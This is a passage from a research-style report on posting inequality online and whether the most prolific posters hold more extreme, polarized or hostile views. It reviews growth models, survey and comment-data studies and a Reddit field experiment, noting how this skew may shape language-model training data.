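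Another possibility is that contributing makes people more likely to continue. Wilkinson (2008), in *Strong regularities in online peer production*, found that a person's chance of stopping is inversely proportional to the number of contributions they have made. If the chance of stopping after n posts is k/n, the proportion of people who get beyond n posts falls as n^(−k), which is a power law with exponent k + 1. For the exponent to be 2.11, as in the earlier example, 11% of the people who reach a tenth post would have to stop there, and 1.1% of those who reach a hundredth. If the chance of stopping were constant, the distribution would be close to an exponential, and the top 10% would write only about a third of the posts.

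Wu, Wilkinson and Huberman (2009), in *Feedback loops of attention in peer production*, proposed that people keep contributing because their work gets attention. In their model, a contributor continues if the latest contribution attracts enough attention and otherwise stops. Prolific contributors gain followers, who bring attention to the next contribution, so the chance of stopping after n contributions falls in proportion to 1/n. Across 2.7 million Digg stories and 9.9 million YouTube videos, the number of followers and the attention per item both rose roughly in proportion to past contributions. Among 30,157 Digg users who submitted at least five stories and then stopped, just over 4% of the fifth-to-last stories became popular, compared with 2% of the last ones. YouTube users' final videos were also less popular than other videos from the same weeks.

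In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon had described a more general process, now usually called cumulative advantage, to explain why word frequencies, city sizes and scientists' publication counts are all so skewed. When the model is applied to a forum, each new post comes from a newcomer with a fixed probability α, and otherwise from an existing member with a probability proportional to the number of posts that member has already written. Someone with 100 posts is therefore ten times as likely to write the next one as someone with ten. The exponent settles at 1 + 1/(1−α), which is 2.11 when one post in ten comes from a newcomer, again matching the example. Everyone in this model starts out identical, and the members who end up posting the most do so because they were lucky and arrived early.

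Small changes in such growth models can determine whether they produce a lognormal or a power law. Blenn and Van Mieghem recount a long dispute about the sizes of cities. If cities grow and shrink by random percentages, their sizes approach a lognormal, but if no city can fall below a minimum size, the result is a power law. So even a perfect test of which curve fits the data would not show what mechanism produced it.

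### Which observations tell the mechanisms apart

Researchers can learn more by following individuals than by fitting curves to totals. If people differ from the start, heavy posters should post often from their first weeks, and their posting rates should not depend on how much they have already written. Under cumulative advantage, a person's posting rate should rise with their total, and the earliest members should be heavily over-represented among the top posters. Under Wilkinson's rule, the rate can stay the same, but each person should become less likely to quit with every post.

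The falling chance of quitting follows from the distribution itself, so it isn't direct evidence for reinforcement. Wu and colleagues show that whenever totals follow a power law, the proportion of people reaching n contributions who stop there must fall roughly as 1/n. This can happen without anyone changing, because the people most likely to quit do so early. On Essembly, with a 0.8% chance of leaving each day, someone who votes once a day has a 0.8% chance of stopping after any given vote, while someone who votes ten times a day has a chance of about 0.08%. Those who reach a thousand votes are mostly fast voters, so their chance of stopping after each vote is low even though their commitment hasn't grown.

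The same problem affects the rise in attention on Digg and YouTube. Only people who submitted at least a hundred items appear in the average for the hundredth item, and they may have been popular all along. The drop in popularity before people quit is better evidence, since it compares earlier and later submissions by the same users. But the drop is small, and about 95% of the stories submitted fifth from last also failed to become popular, yet those users kept submitting. People who are losing interest may also submit weaker stories, in which case their loss of interest would explain the decline in attention.

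Some evidence favours fixed differences between people. On Essembly, members' rates of activity were almost unrelated to how long they stayed (a correlation of −0.06), whereas under reinforcement we would expect busier members to stay longer. The calculation may hide a weak link, because dividing by length of stay to get the rate pushes the correlation down. But individual rates also changed over time, rising for some people and falling for others, so they were not entirely fixed.

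Muchnik and colleagues studied whether activity leads to social ties or ties lead to activity, using data from four Wikipedias and a Russian news-sharing site, news2.ru. Among equally active people, the number of incoming ties varied in a simple random pattern around an average set by their activity, but activity did not vary this way among people with the same number of incoming ties. They concluded that activity causes ties, which is evidence against the idea that people post prolifically mainly because they have followers. However, they inferred the direction from statistical patterns rather than an experiment, and they acknowledge that nobody has proved the method reliable in a case like theirs. They also don't explain why activity differs so enormously between people.

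The exponent can sometimes rule out a mechanism. Simon's model with a constant share of newcomers always gives an exponent above 2. The estimates for Spanish Wikipedia (1.75) and for votes on Essembly (1.45) are both lower, so the simplest version of cumulative advantage does not fit either site. A version in which newcomers become scarcer over time could still fit.

An experiment would be more convincing than any of this evidence. A platform could show some randomly chosen newcomers' posts to more readers and see whether those people were still posting a year later. Hogg and Szabo make the general point that many causal models can produce the same observations, and that randomized trials would be the proper way to choose between them. If attention keeps people posting, audiences and ranking algorithms influence who becomes prolific, and therefore whose writing a language model learns from.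 They may also favour some kinds of opinion over others.

### Extremist forums and ordinary ones

None of these mechanisms depends on what people are writing about, which suggests that extreme concentration should also appear in communities without extreme politics. *Super- (and hyper-) posters on extremist forums* (2022) examined 12.6 million posts from eight far-right forums, seven Salafi-jihadist forums and two forums for incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for their own lack of sexual relationships. It used four non-extremist forums on assorted subjects as controls.

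All 17 extremist forums had a Gini coefficient above 0.8, and their average was 0.874, compared with 0.843 for the control forums. The gap of 0.031 is smaller than the standard deviation among the extremist forums (0.037), and smaller than the gap between the two curves in the worked example, which have the same top 10% share. A forum's ideology, language and amount of activity made no visible difference. With only four controls, a modest effect of extremism could have gone undetected, but the controls' high average shows that a small group can write most of the posts in non-extremist forums too.

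The researchers also used an algorithm that groups users with similar numbers of posts. It divided the users of every forum, including the controls, into four classes, which the researchers named hypo-, normo-, super- and hyper-posters. Such an algorithm will split even a smooth curve into groups, so the classes may not correspond to distinct types of people, and the researchers describe a continuum. They judged from graphs that posting followed a "power-type curve", without running the tests that ruled out such a curve on Slashdot. In the three forums whose networks they mapped, all the hyper-posters were well connected, but some less active members were more central to the discussion.

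## Whether the most active users hold more extreme views

Posting was only slightly more unequal on far-right and jihadist forums than on forums about ordinary subjects. But that comparison was between communities, so it doesn't show whether the most active users within a site hold different views from everyone else. Surveys and large collections of comments offer evidence on this, but their results often seem to conflict, mainly because researchers use "extreme" to mean several different things.

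### Four meanings of "extreme"

Ideological position is where a person stands, for example on a scale from very conservative to very liberal. Strength of opinion is how firmly the person holds a view, such as "strongly disapprove" rather than "disapprove". Affective polarization is how much more warmly a person feels toward one political party than toward the other. Hostile tone refers to features of a person's writing, such as insults, slurs and threats. A committed communist may write politely, and someone with moderate views on taxes and immigration may loathe the other party and insult its supporters every day.

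Comparing averages can also hide extreme views. Suppose everyone who only reads a forum is at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, while half of those who post are at 0 and half are at 10. Both groups average 5, although no reader agrees with any poster. According to Iyer's *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (2025), Oswald, Schulz and colleagues warn in *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) that outspoken users can mislead observers about both which way the majority leans and how widely opinions vary.

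"The most active users" is ambiguous too. It can mean people who post a lot on any topic or people who post a lot about politics. On Twitter these groups only partly overlap, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

### What the busiest Twitter users believe

Americans who tweet the most have much the same opinions as other American Twitter users, at least on the questions Pew has asked. Wojcik and Hughes compared the most active 10% with the other 90% in late 2018:

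| | Most active 10% | Other 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, or lean Democratic | 61% | 60% |
| Say black people are treated less fairly than white people | 64% | 64% |
| Say immigrants strengthen the country | 70% | 65% |
| Say women still face significant obstacles to getting ahead | 69% | 62% |

The top tenth included only about 280 people, so chance alone could shift any percentage in the first column by five or six points, and the two largest gaps may be partly noise. The groups differed more in gender and in whether they tweeted about politics. Women made up 65% of the most active users and 48% of the rest, and 42% of the most active users said they had tweeted about politics in the past 30 days, compared with 13% of the others.

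Three years later, Pew Research Center again found that high-volume and low-volume tweeters had broadly similar attitudes and backgrounds, except that the high-volume group was younger, with 44% under 30 compared with 20% of the low-volume group. Pew set a low dividing line of 20 tweets a month over the life of the account. This put a third of users in the high-volume group, so a difference confined to the top 1% or 2% would hardly have shown up.

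In the same survey, high-volume tweeters were about twice as likely to say they had experienced harassment on the site (24% against 11%), but less likely to call the tone or civility of its discussions a major problem. They may have grown used to rudeness, or people who mind it may post less. The survey did not measure how hostile their own tweets were.

Party affiliation has not always matched so closely. In 2020, Pew found that 69% of highly active users were Democrats or leaned that way, according to VentureBeat's *Pew finds 69% of Twitter's most prolific users are Democrats* (2020). The most active tenth of Democrats also tweeted 157 times a month, compared with 79 for the most active tenth of Republicans. The difference from 2018 could be a real change or a result of the different sample.

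These questions measure only which side people take, not how far from the centre they stand or how strongly they feel, so two groups could give identical answers even if one was much more extreme.

### Strong opinions and dislike of the other party

For its study of political tweets around the 2018 midterm elections, Pew Research Center asked users how strongly they felt about President Donald Trump. It grouped them by their opinion of him and calculated how much each group had tweeted over the year.

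| Opinion of Trump | Share of users | Share of all tweets | Share of tweets about national politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly approve | 15% | 11% | 25% |
| Approve, not strongly | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Disapprove, not strongly | 12% | 3% | 1% |
| Strongly disapprove | 55% | 80% | 72% |

People with a strong opinion either way were 70% of users and wrote 97% of the tweets about national politics, twelve times as many per person as people with milder opinions. They also wrote 91% of all tweets, about four times as many per person. At least on this one question, then, people with strong opinions tweeted more in general.

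However, strong disapprovers wrote far more than their share of tweets, while strong approvers wrote somewhat less than theirs. A few dozen very active disapprovers could also have raised their group's total a great deal.

Strong opinions of Trump were also common in the general public, where 48% strongly disapproved and 29% strongly approved. That total of 77% means Twitter users were slightly less likely than other Americans to feel strongly. The minority with mild opinions were missing from the tweets mainly because they posted so little.

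The same study measured feelings toward the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Pew Research Center counted a rating below 25 as very cold. Among Republicans who tweeted about national politics, 51% gave Democrats a very cold rating, compared with about a third of other Republican users. Among Democrats who tweeted about national politics, 54% gave Republicans a very cold rating, which was also higher than among other Democrats on the site, though the gap was smaller. Users needed only five tweets in a year, two of them political, to count as tweeting about politics. The comparison therefore separates people who sometimes discuss politics from people who rarely or never do, and provides little evidence about the most prolific users.

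The 6% of US adults on Twitter who wrote 73% of political tweets were further from the ideological centre than other users. Pew Research Center, which calls this group "prolific political tweeters", asked people to place themselves on an 11-point scale and counted the three points at each end as very conservative or very liberal. Of the prolific political tweeters, 55% chose one of those points, compared with 28% of users who did not tweet about politics, according to Slashdot's *Just 6% of US Adults On Twitter Account For 73% of Political Tweets*.

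This is consistent with the earlier finding that the busiest users resemble everyone else. Pew chose the 6% partly by the share of their tweets that were political, and people near the ends of the scale devote more of their tweets to politics. Among Republicans, 25% of tweets from conservatives mentioned national politics, compared with 9% from moderates and liberals. Among Democrats, the figures were 17% for liberals and 5% for the rest. A ranking by political tweets will therefore favour people with strong ideological views, even if a ranking by total tweets doesn't.

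### Two election surveys

The best evidence on affective polarization comes from *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025). It uses the American National Election Studies, which survey a representative sample of US citizens around each presidential election. The post-election surveys had 7,449 respondents in 2020 and 4,964 in 2024. Because the survey samples addresses, it includes people who use no social media.

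For each person, Törnberg calculated affective polarization as the difference between their thermometer ratings of the two main parties:

affective polarization = |rating of Republicans − rating of Democrats|

The measure is the difference between a person's ratings of the two parties, so someone who rates one at 90 and the other at 10 scores 80. It misses people who despise both parties, because someone who rates both at 10 scores 0, and some of these people may post a great deal.

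Törnberg then sorted people into eight groups by score and compared how often people in each group said they posted about politics. On both Facebook and Twitter/X, in both years, people with similar feelings toward both parties posted least, and posting rose with polarization. People posted less about politics in 2024 at every level of polarization, but Törnberg describes the link between polarization and posting as steeper that year, particularly on X.

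These are people's own reports of how often they post, and committed partisans may remember or exaggerate their political posts more than others do. Pew, which counted tweets, also found colder feelings among people who tweeted about politics, so misreporting probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The election survey covered only political posts, so it cannot show whether people who write constantly about football or cooking are polarized.

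Törnberg also estimated how much of the posting came from each party's voters. He weighted each person by how often they said they posted, using weights of 20, 10, 5, 2 and 0, from several times a day to never. He then subtracted the Republican share of the weighted total from the Democratic share. In 2020, Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points on Twitter (now X). By 2024, Republican voters had a modest lead, a swing of about 50 points. X's user base also moved toward Republicans, but by much less, and it still leaned slightly Democratic. On Facebook, the shift was modest on every measure.

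A few people can produce a swing of this size. Suppose 100 voters use a site, 52 of them Democrats and 48 Republicans. At first, ten Democrats and four Republicans each post 20 times a month, and everyone else only reads. Democrats write 71% of the posts, a lead of 43 points. If five of those Democrats stop posting and two more Republicans start posting at the same rate, Republicans lead by 9 points. Seven people have changed their habits and no one has left the site, but the lead has swung by 52 points. Törnberg found something similar on X, where many Democrats kept visiting but posted far less.

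The weights are rough guesses that probably understate the influence of the busiest accounts, because they count the heaviest posters only ten times as much as the lightest. In real records, one user may write thousands of times as many posts as another. The estimate for X is also based on the fairly small number of respondents who voted, used the site and posted about politics on it. The direction of the swing is clear, though its exact size is uncertain.

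The reversal shows that prolific posters have no fixed political leaning. On X they were strongly partisan in both years, but most favored the Democrats in 2020, and slightly more favored the Republicans than the Democrats in 2024. A collection of political posts from 2020 would slant differently from one gathered in 2024, even if equally polarized people wrote both. Partisan balance doesn't measure how extreme users are, though, since a site could consist entirely of moderate Democrats.

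### Hostile comments on Naver

Kim and Noh studied what prolific commenters in South Korea write, though not what they believe. They analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million Naver News users posted under each day's most-read articles between January 2008 and September 2020. The most active 10% of users wrote about half of the comments. To see whether these users were also more hostile, Kim and Noh took 1% of the comments from each of three groups and used a language model to sort them into civil, uncivil and hateful.

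Uncivil comments contained profanity or personal attacks. Hateful comments demeaned people because of their race or nationality, region, sex, religion, age or sexuality.

| Commenters | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Most active 10%, without the top 1% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Most active 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

These figures are shares of comments, so writing more does not by itself raise a person's score. A comment from the top 1% was more than two and a half times as likely to be hateful as one from the least active 40%. Even so, about 85% of the top 1%'s comments were not hateful, and incivility was common in every group. The differences are between small and medium by a standard measure of effect size.

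The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much weighting commenters by volume changes the share of hateful comments. Suppose the less active 90% of commenters all wrote hateful comments at the same rate as the least active 40%, and the most active 10% averaged about 13%. Each group wrote half of the comments, so about 10% of all comments would be hateful. If each commenter counted equally, the share would be about 6%. The true gap is probably smaller, because commenters in the middle of the ranking are likely to be more hostile than those at the bottom.

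The classifier, KC-Electra, was trained on a public set of hand-labelled Korean sentences. It scored 0.87 out of 1 on that set by F1, a common measure of accuracy. However, roughly half of the sentences were hostile, and a classifier that performs well on such a mixture may do worse on real comments. Kim and Noh were also concerned that it would flag neutral remarks about women or a religion as hateful, so they added neutral sentences to the training data. Any such errors that remained could inflate the figures for frequent commenters, who may simply mention social groups more often.

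Repeating the analysis with four other Korean language models gave different percentages but ranked the groups in the same order. Depending on the model, hateful comments made up 16% to 19% of what the most active 1% of users wrote and 6% to 8% of what the least active 40% wrote. All five models learned from the same labelled sentences, so they may share some mistakes. They may also all miss coded insults, which are easy to invent in Korean by recombining characters.

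Automated accounts posting repeated abuse seem unlikely to explain the gap, because when the researchers checked the top 1% for duplicate and near-duplicate comments, they found only a small number of highly repetitive users. A preference for political stories among frequent commenters also looks like a weak explanation, because the gap appeared in other areas of news too, although it was especially wide in politics. However, the analysis pools almost 13 years of comments. If Naver became more hostile over time, and the heaviest commenters wrote mostly in the later years, some of the gap would reflect when people commented rather than who they were.

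### Toxic accounts on Reddit

According to a widely quoted statistic, 3% of Reddit accounts produce a third of the site's content. The figure comes from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) and is easy to misread. The researchers analyzed English comments of 15 to 300 characters from January 2020 to June 2021, excluding adults-only communities. Google's Perspective API, a set of classifiers for abusive language, scored each comment for severe toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers counted an account as abusive if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9.

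By this definition, 3.1% of accounts were abusive, and they wrote 33.3% of all comments on the site, toxic or not. About 14 million of their 559 million comments, less than 3%, were toxic. The data can't show what share of toxic comments came from a small group of users, because the researchers did not count any comment from non-abusive accounts as toxic. The 3.1% therefore wrote all of the toxic comments by definition.

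The method is also bound to pick out prolific posters. Someone who posts more has more chances to cross the line once. If every comment has the same probability q of scoring above 0.9, whoever wrote it, then the chance that an account with n comments counts as abusive is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

About 0.09% of the comments in the study scored above 0.9. If every comment has that chance of scoring above 0.9, an account with 10 comments has a 0.9% chance of counting as abusive, one with 100 comments has a 9% chance, and one with 1,000 has a 59% chance.

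A result like Reddit's could arise on a site where everyone is equally likely to be toxic in any given comment. If 95% of accounts wrote 10 comments each and 5% wrote 1,000 each, about 3.8% of accounts would count as abusive, and they would have written half of all the comments. The combination of 3.1% and 33.3% on Reddit is therefore not evidence that prolific posters are more hostile.

Details from the study support this reading. The abusive accounts wrote about 600 comments each on average, and the others about 40. Nearly two thirds of the abusive accounts had only one comment that scored above 0.9. If the researchers had required two such comments, about 1% of accounts would have counted as abusive, and if they had required five, 0.3%. A researcher who checked a sample by hand judged about three in ten of the high-scoring comments not to be toxic. Some accounts must therefore have been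 counted as abusive because of a classifier's mistake, which is also more likely to happen to people who post a lot.

Comparing rates of toxicity avoids the problem, and on Reddit the rates do not clearly rise with activity. Kumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.01 between the number of comments an account posted and toxic behaviour. They also sorted about half of the abusive accounts into three types. The typical "occasional" abuser wrote 521 comments, of which 2.4% were toxic. The typical "moderate" abuser wrote 144, with 7.2% toxic, and the typical "serial" abuser wrote 25, with 18% toxic.

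The way these accounts were selected makes the less active ones look more toxic. Every account in this group had at least one toxic comment, and a single comment is 4% of the output of someone with 25 comments but only 0.2% for someone with 521. The results therefore don't show that prolific posters are gentler than others. The correlation is also inconclusive, because a few very large accounts can dominate any correlation with the number of posts. A better comparison would rank accounts by activity alone and sample comments from each group, as Kim and Noh did on Naver.

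The 3.1% figure also depends heavily on the toxicity threshold. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, reanalysed the same data with lower thresholds. The share of accounts with at least one severely toxic comment rose to 13.9% at a score of 0.8, 20.6% at 0.7 and 33.1% at 0.5. The 33.1% is almost certainly too high, because when Kumar and colleagues checked comments by people who had never scored above 0.9, they found that only about one in five of the comments scoring above 0.5 was toxic.

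In three surveys with a total of 1,090 Americans, Lee and colleagues compared people's beliefs with the real figures. On average, participants guessed that more than 40% of Reddit users had posted something severely toxic, which is too high even at the loosest threshold. They mainly overestimated how many people were involved, since they could recognise such comments well and their guess about how much of Reddit's content came from these accounts was nearly right.

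In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, a December 2024 review of research in psychology and political science, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue more broadly that the norms people see on social media are often more extreme than those offline, which gives people a false idea of what others think. The research blog beSpacific listed the review under the heading *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic online content*. The Reddit data do not establish that claim. High activity and hostility also need separate evidence, because a small group could write most of the toxic comments just by writing most of the comments, without being more hostile per comment than anyone else.

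### People who share false news

Sharing of false news is even more concentrated. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg matched 664,391 Twitter accounts to registered US voters and followed them from August to November 2020. Just 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. The researchers judged whole websites by their editorial standards and did not check individual stories.

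These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the panel average. Women made up 59% of them, and 64% were registered Republicans, a higher share than in any comparison group. The researchers estimated that at most 7% were bots. The rest seem to have posted by hand, and retweets made up three quarters of the average supersharer's posts. Similarly, *The voice of few, the opinions of many* divided people who spread false news about COVID-19 on Twitter into 14% who created content and 86% who repeated what others had written.

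A study that selects people for sharing a lot of fake news cannot show what prolific posters in general are like. The comparison with reliable news is more useful. A group of 11,199 people, or 1.7% of the panel, posted 80% of the links to other political news. A small minority therefore posted most of the political news of both kinds, though the group responsible for fake news was about a fifth as large. The groups overlapped, with supersharers especially common among the heaviest sharers of reliable news. Each supersharer posted an average of 16 links to political news a day, about three of them to fake news sites.

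An earlier study connects sharing false news to ideological position, although sharing false news doesn't quite match any of the four meanings of "extreme". In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), quoted by a forum user named Five (2024), Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues looked at people who had shared political content during the campaign. Fewer than 5% of those on the left or in the centre had shared fake news, compared with 11% on the right and 21% on the extreme right. As with toxic comments on Reddit, one link was enough for a person to be counted, so the difference could partly arise if people on the extreme right shared more political links.

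An earlier study of Facebook, which Lee and colleagues used for comparison, found that 8.5% of users had shared false news and fewer than 0.5% had shared ten or more articles. Sharing false news was therefore rare, but these figures don't show whether the people who did it were prolific in other ways.

### Where the evidence is strongest

The best-supported claim is that Americans who post more about politics on Facebook and Twitter/X are more affectively polarized, meaning that they like their own party more, relative to the other one, than people who post less. Törnberg found this in two representative surveys four years apart, and Pew's thermometer ratings also support it for Twitter. There is also good evidence that more active Twitter users hold stronger opinions, though it comes from only one study, which asked about one president.

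Americans who tweeted most heavily about politics were about twice as likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative as those who did not tweet about it. Pew found that the people who tweet most overall differed little from other users in party or opinions, but it did not report how far their views were from the centre.

The evidence that the most active users write in a more hostile tone comes mainly from South Korea. The Naver evidence includes a very large record of comments and a fair comparison of rates, but it covers only comments under popular news stories. The Reddit study covers many more subjects and gives no good reason to think that its prolific posters are more hostile per comment.

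The difference between political and other text therefore matters for a language model's training data. Someone who writes thousands of posts about politics is probably more partisan than the average reader of those posts. There is much less reason to expect unusual political views from someone who writes thousands of film reviews or programming answers, and their text may contain few political opinions.

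## Why some people post far more than others about politics

Americans with strong feelings about the two parties post more about politics, but the surveys that found this don't show why. Polarized people may be more interested in politics, mind arguments less, or enjoy approval from people who agree with them. Less polarized people might post just as much if they didn't expect a bad reaction. Whose opinions are missing from a site's posts depends on which explanation is right.

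An explanation of unequal posting has to cover both why many people write little or nothing and why a few write so much. Kim and Noh attribute the inequality in comments on the news site Naver mainly to the most active commenters writing too much, rather than to everyone else writing too little. They compared each group's output with an equal share. But when some people write more than average, others must write less, so this comparison can't show which group's behaviour needs explaining.

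Interest in politics can't fully explain who stays silent. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) point out in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* that lurkers need some interest too, or they wouldn't be reading political discussions.

### The spiral of silence

In her 1974 article *The Spiral of Silence*, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that fear of isolation keeps people quiet about opinions that seem to be losing ground. Others then hear those opinions less often and conclude that they are rarer than they are. This discourages more of the people who hold them from speaking up, and the process repeats.

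To test this, Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers were discussing a controversial subject. In August 1972, she compared two groups who both expected the country to become socialist. Of the 229 people who welcomed this, 53% wanted to join the conversation, compared with 28% of the 388 who considered it a danger. Supporters of socialism made up 37% of the two groups combined, but slightly more than half of those who wanted to join the conversation.

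The difference remained when Noelle-Neumann took political interest into account. Among people interested in politics, 67% of those who welcomed socialism would have talked about it, compared with 43% of those who feared it. Among everyone else, the figures were 34% and 16%. Interest made a somewhat larger difference than being on the side that seemed to be winning. Age may also have contributed, because younger people were generally more willing to talk and may have viewed socialism more favourably.

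Two of the twelve topics in the surveys did not fit the theory. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were clearly in the minority but at least as willing to speak as the majority. Noelle-Neumann suggested that a long dispute can reduce a minority to a "hard core" who no longer care about disapproval.

Later research supports a link between believing that others agree with you and speaking up. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski found this link in a 2018 meta-analysis of 66 studies, cited in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication*. It was strongest when people talked with family, friends or neighbours, so it may be weaker among strangers online.

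In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) tested whether Reddit users withhold opinions they think are in the minority. They surveyed 58 active members of twelve political communities about topics such as affirmative action and military spending. For each topic, participants chose the view they agreed with, judged whether most members shared it, and rated how likely they would be to post it if nobody else had. They were likely to post about 28% of the opinions they thought were in the minority, and about half of those they thought most members shared. The paper's headline figure, that people who think they are in the minority stay silent 72% of the time, therefore includes a lot of silence that has nothing to do with being in a minority.

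Suppose 60 members of a forum hold one view, 40 hold the opposite view, and everyone knows which is more common. At roughly these rates, 30 members of the majority and 11 of the minority would post, so 73% of the people posting would hold the majority view. The forum would look more one-sided to a newcomer than it really is.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap on r/politics, a large Reddit community for US political news. Of the links posted there, 74% led to liberal-leaning sources, while 59% of active members described themselves as liberal. But a few very prolific liberals could produce this gap even if no conservative felt pressure to stay silent. The survey asked about hypothetical posts, and people may behave differently in a real discussion.

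If people withhold minority opinions because they fear disapproval, they should be less reluctant to express them anonymously. Upvotes on Reddit are anonymous, and participants said they would upvote 65% of the minority opinions they agreed with and 83% of the majority opinions they agreed with. This gap was smaller in relative terms than the gap for posting, and it was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. People were also less willing to post minority opinions in communities whose moderators removed more content, but it is unclear from the data whether the removals caused this.

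Prolific posters may influence which opinions seem safe to express. In an online experiment, Nekmat, of the National University of Singapore, found that people were more willing to comment when they thought the other commenters agreed with them. Agreement with opinion polls had no such effect overall. If people judge what others think from the comments in front of them, a small group that writes most of the comments can discourage a majority who disagree from commenting.

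### Why people with strong opinions speak anyway

The economist Timur Kuran described the decision to speak as a trade-off between reputation and honesty. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wanted to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. His answer was that people who dislike a government hide their opposition while the opposition looks weak. The benefit that a person with private opinion x gets from publicly supporting y is

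V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the reputational benefit, which grows with the number of people who publicly support the same side. N is the benefit of being honest, which falls as the gap between x and y widens. One person's statement has almost no effect on the political outcome, so the model leaves that effect out.

Everyone in Kuran's model publicly supports either the government or the opposition, so we have to add silence as an option to apply it to a forum. Suppose silence is worth 0 and posting an unpopular opinion carries a penalty of 3, for hostile replies and lost standing. Someone who disagrees mildly with the majority gets 1 from speaking honestly, for a total of −2, and stays silent. Someone who disagrees strongly gets 5, for a total of 2, and posts. People who agree with the majority face no penalty and may post even if they don't care much. The posted dissent would then come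 only from the strongest dissenters, so readers would see a wider split than actually exists.

The Reddit survey fits this pattern in one respect: participants were more willing to post opinions that they held more strongly.

Rasmusen (1996), in a review of Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, raised several objections to the fuller version of the theory presented there. Many people have no wish to express themselves at all. Others may exaggerate their opinions to influence a decision, especially in a small group. And someone who adopts the majority view may have learned from other people's judgment rather than be hiding a different opinion. Extreme posts can therefore come from people with less extreme private opinions, and apparent agreement can be sincere.

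### An experiment in six Reddit communities

Oswald and colleagues could study lurkers as well as posters because they recruited people before the discussion began. They advertised on Reddit for participants in the United States, surveyed them, and assigned 520 at random to six new private communities. From 10 June to 5 July 2024, the researchers posted statements on 20 political issues in each community, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Participants could comment as much or as little as they liked, and answered a survey at the end of each week.

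Two communities offered payment for commenting, two had reminders to be civil, and two had neither. In total, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, an average of nearly 18 each. The most active person wrote 114. The other 189 people wrote no comments. The researchers did not count all of them as lurkers, because some also never answered a weekly survey and had probably lost interest in the study.

To separate the decision to post from the amount of posting, the researchers used a hurdle model, which has two parts. If p is a person's probability of writing at least one comment and λ sets the expected number of comments from people who write any, the model for perceived toxicity is

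log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × toxicity

log λ = c + d × toxicity

In the data, people who saw the discussions as toxic were more likely to write nothing, but among those who did write, people who saw more toxicity wrote more. A single equation for the number of comments would miss this pattern because it would force toxicity to affect whether people write and how much they write in the same direction. Separate equations allow the two effects to be opposite.

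Lurkers were also more likely than posters to consider their group polarized, disrespectful and poorly informed. Among posters, the three strongest predictors of writing more were seeing the group as polarized, the discussions as toxic and the other members as lacking knowledge. Men, people with more interest in politics and people who said they often commented online also wrote more. None of the demographic characteristics predicted whether someone posted at all.

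Posters who thought their opinions were further from the group's wrote more. This fits Kuran's account, in which people with the strongest disagreements speak despite the consequences, but it doesn't fit a simple spiral of silence. The participants mostly agreed with one another, though, so the experiment had few real dissenters.

These opposite effects could cancel out in the total number of comments. In a calm forum of 100 people, 80 might post ten comments each. If the forum becomes hostile, 50 might post 16 each. The total is 800 comments either way, but 30 fewer people are writing them. An analysis of whole discussions could miss this change, which could reconcile the experiment with *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*. That paper concludes that toxicity neither deters people from taking part nor increases engagement.

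The experiment doesn't establish that perceived toxicity causes either silence or heavy posting. The surveys recorded people's perceptions during the discussions. Someone who comments every day will receive more replies, including rude ones, so heavy posting may have made some people see more toxicity. The researchers also tested each perception separately, so they can't say whether toxicity, polarization or ignorance matters most.

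To check whether people were reacting to real hostility, the researchers scored the comments with Google's Perspective API. A community's average toxicity correlated only weakly (0.15) with how toxic its members thought it was. Participation was related both to the measured toxicity and to people's tendency to see more or less toxicity than was measured. But there were only six average scores to compare, one for each community.

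The results for the number of comments may also be less certain than they look. The standard form of the model assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their average, but here it was about 20 times as large. The researchers report that the pattern held in other versions of the model, although the estimates became less precise when they allowed for differences between communities.

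### Payment, reminders and upvotes

In the paid communities, participants earned $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. This favoured less active people, since a second comment on the same day earned nothing. The payment lowered the Gini coefficient, but most of the inequality remained. Some participants said they "could not add anything" or felt intimidated by how sophisticated the discussion was, and a small payment does little to solve either problem.

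Reminders to stay civil, combined with Reddit's automatic filters, didn't reduce toxicity or make participation more equal. There was little toxicity to reduce, since comments averaged 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for the same people's comments elsewhere on Reddit. The researchers didn't punish rudeness, so the result is weak evidence about moderators who delete comments or ban people. Each condition had only two communities, so one unusual group could have changed the outcome.

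Approval from other users may keep people posting. Participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes wrote more the next day. This fits the idea, proposed for Digg and YouTube, that attention encourages contributors to continue. But the researchers didn't assign upvotes at random, and people who write popular comments may be more eager to continue regardless of votes.

Most of the participants were left of centre, and more than half were very interested in politics. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* notes that they also knew researchers were watching. The number of comments they wrote correlated only weakly (0.14) with their "karma", a score Reddit users build up through past activity. The most active people in the experiment therefore did not necessarily post a lot elsewhere.

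### Hostile people or hostile forums

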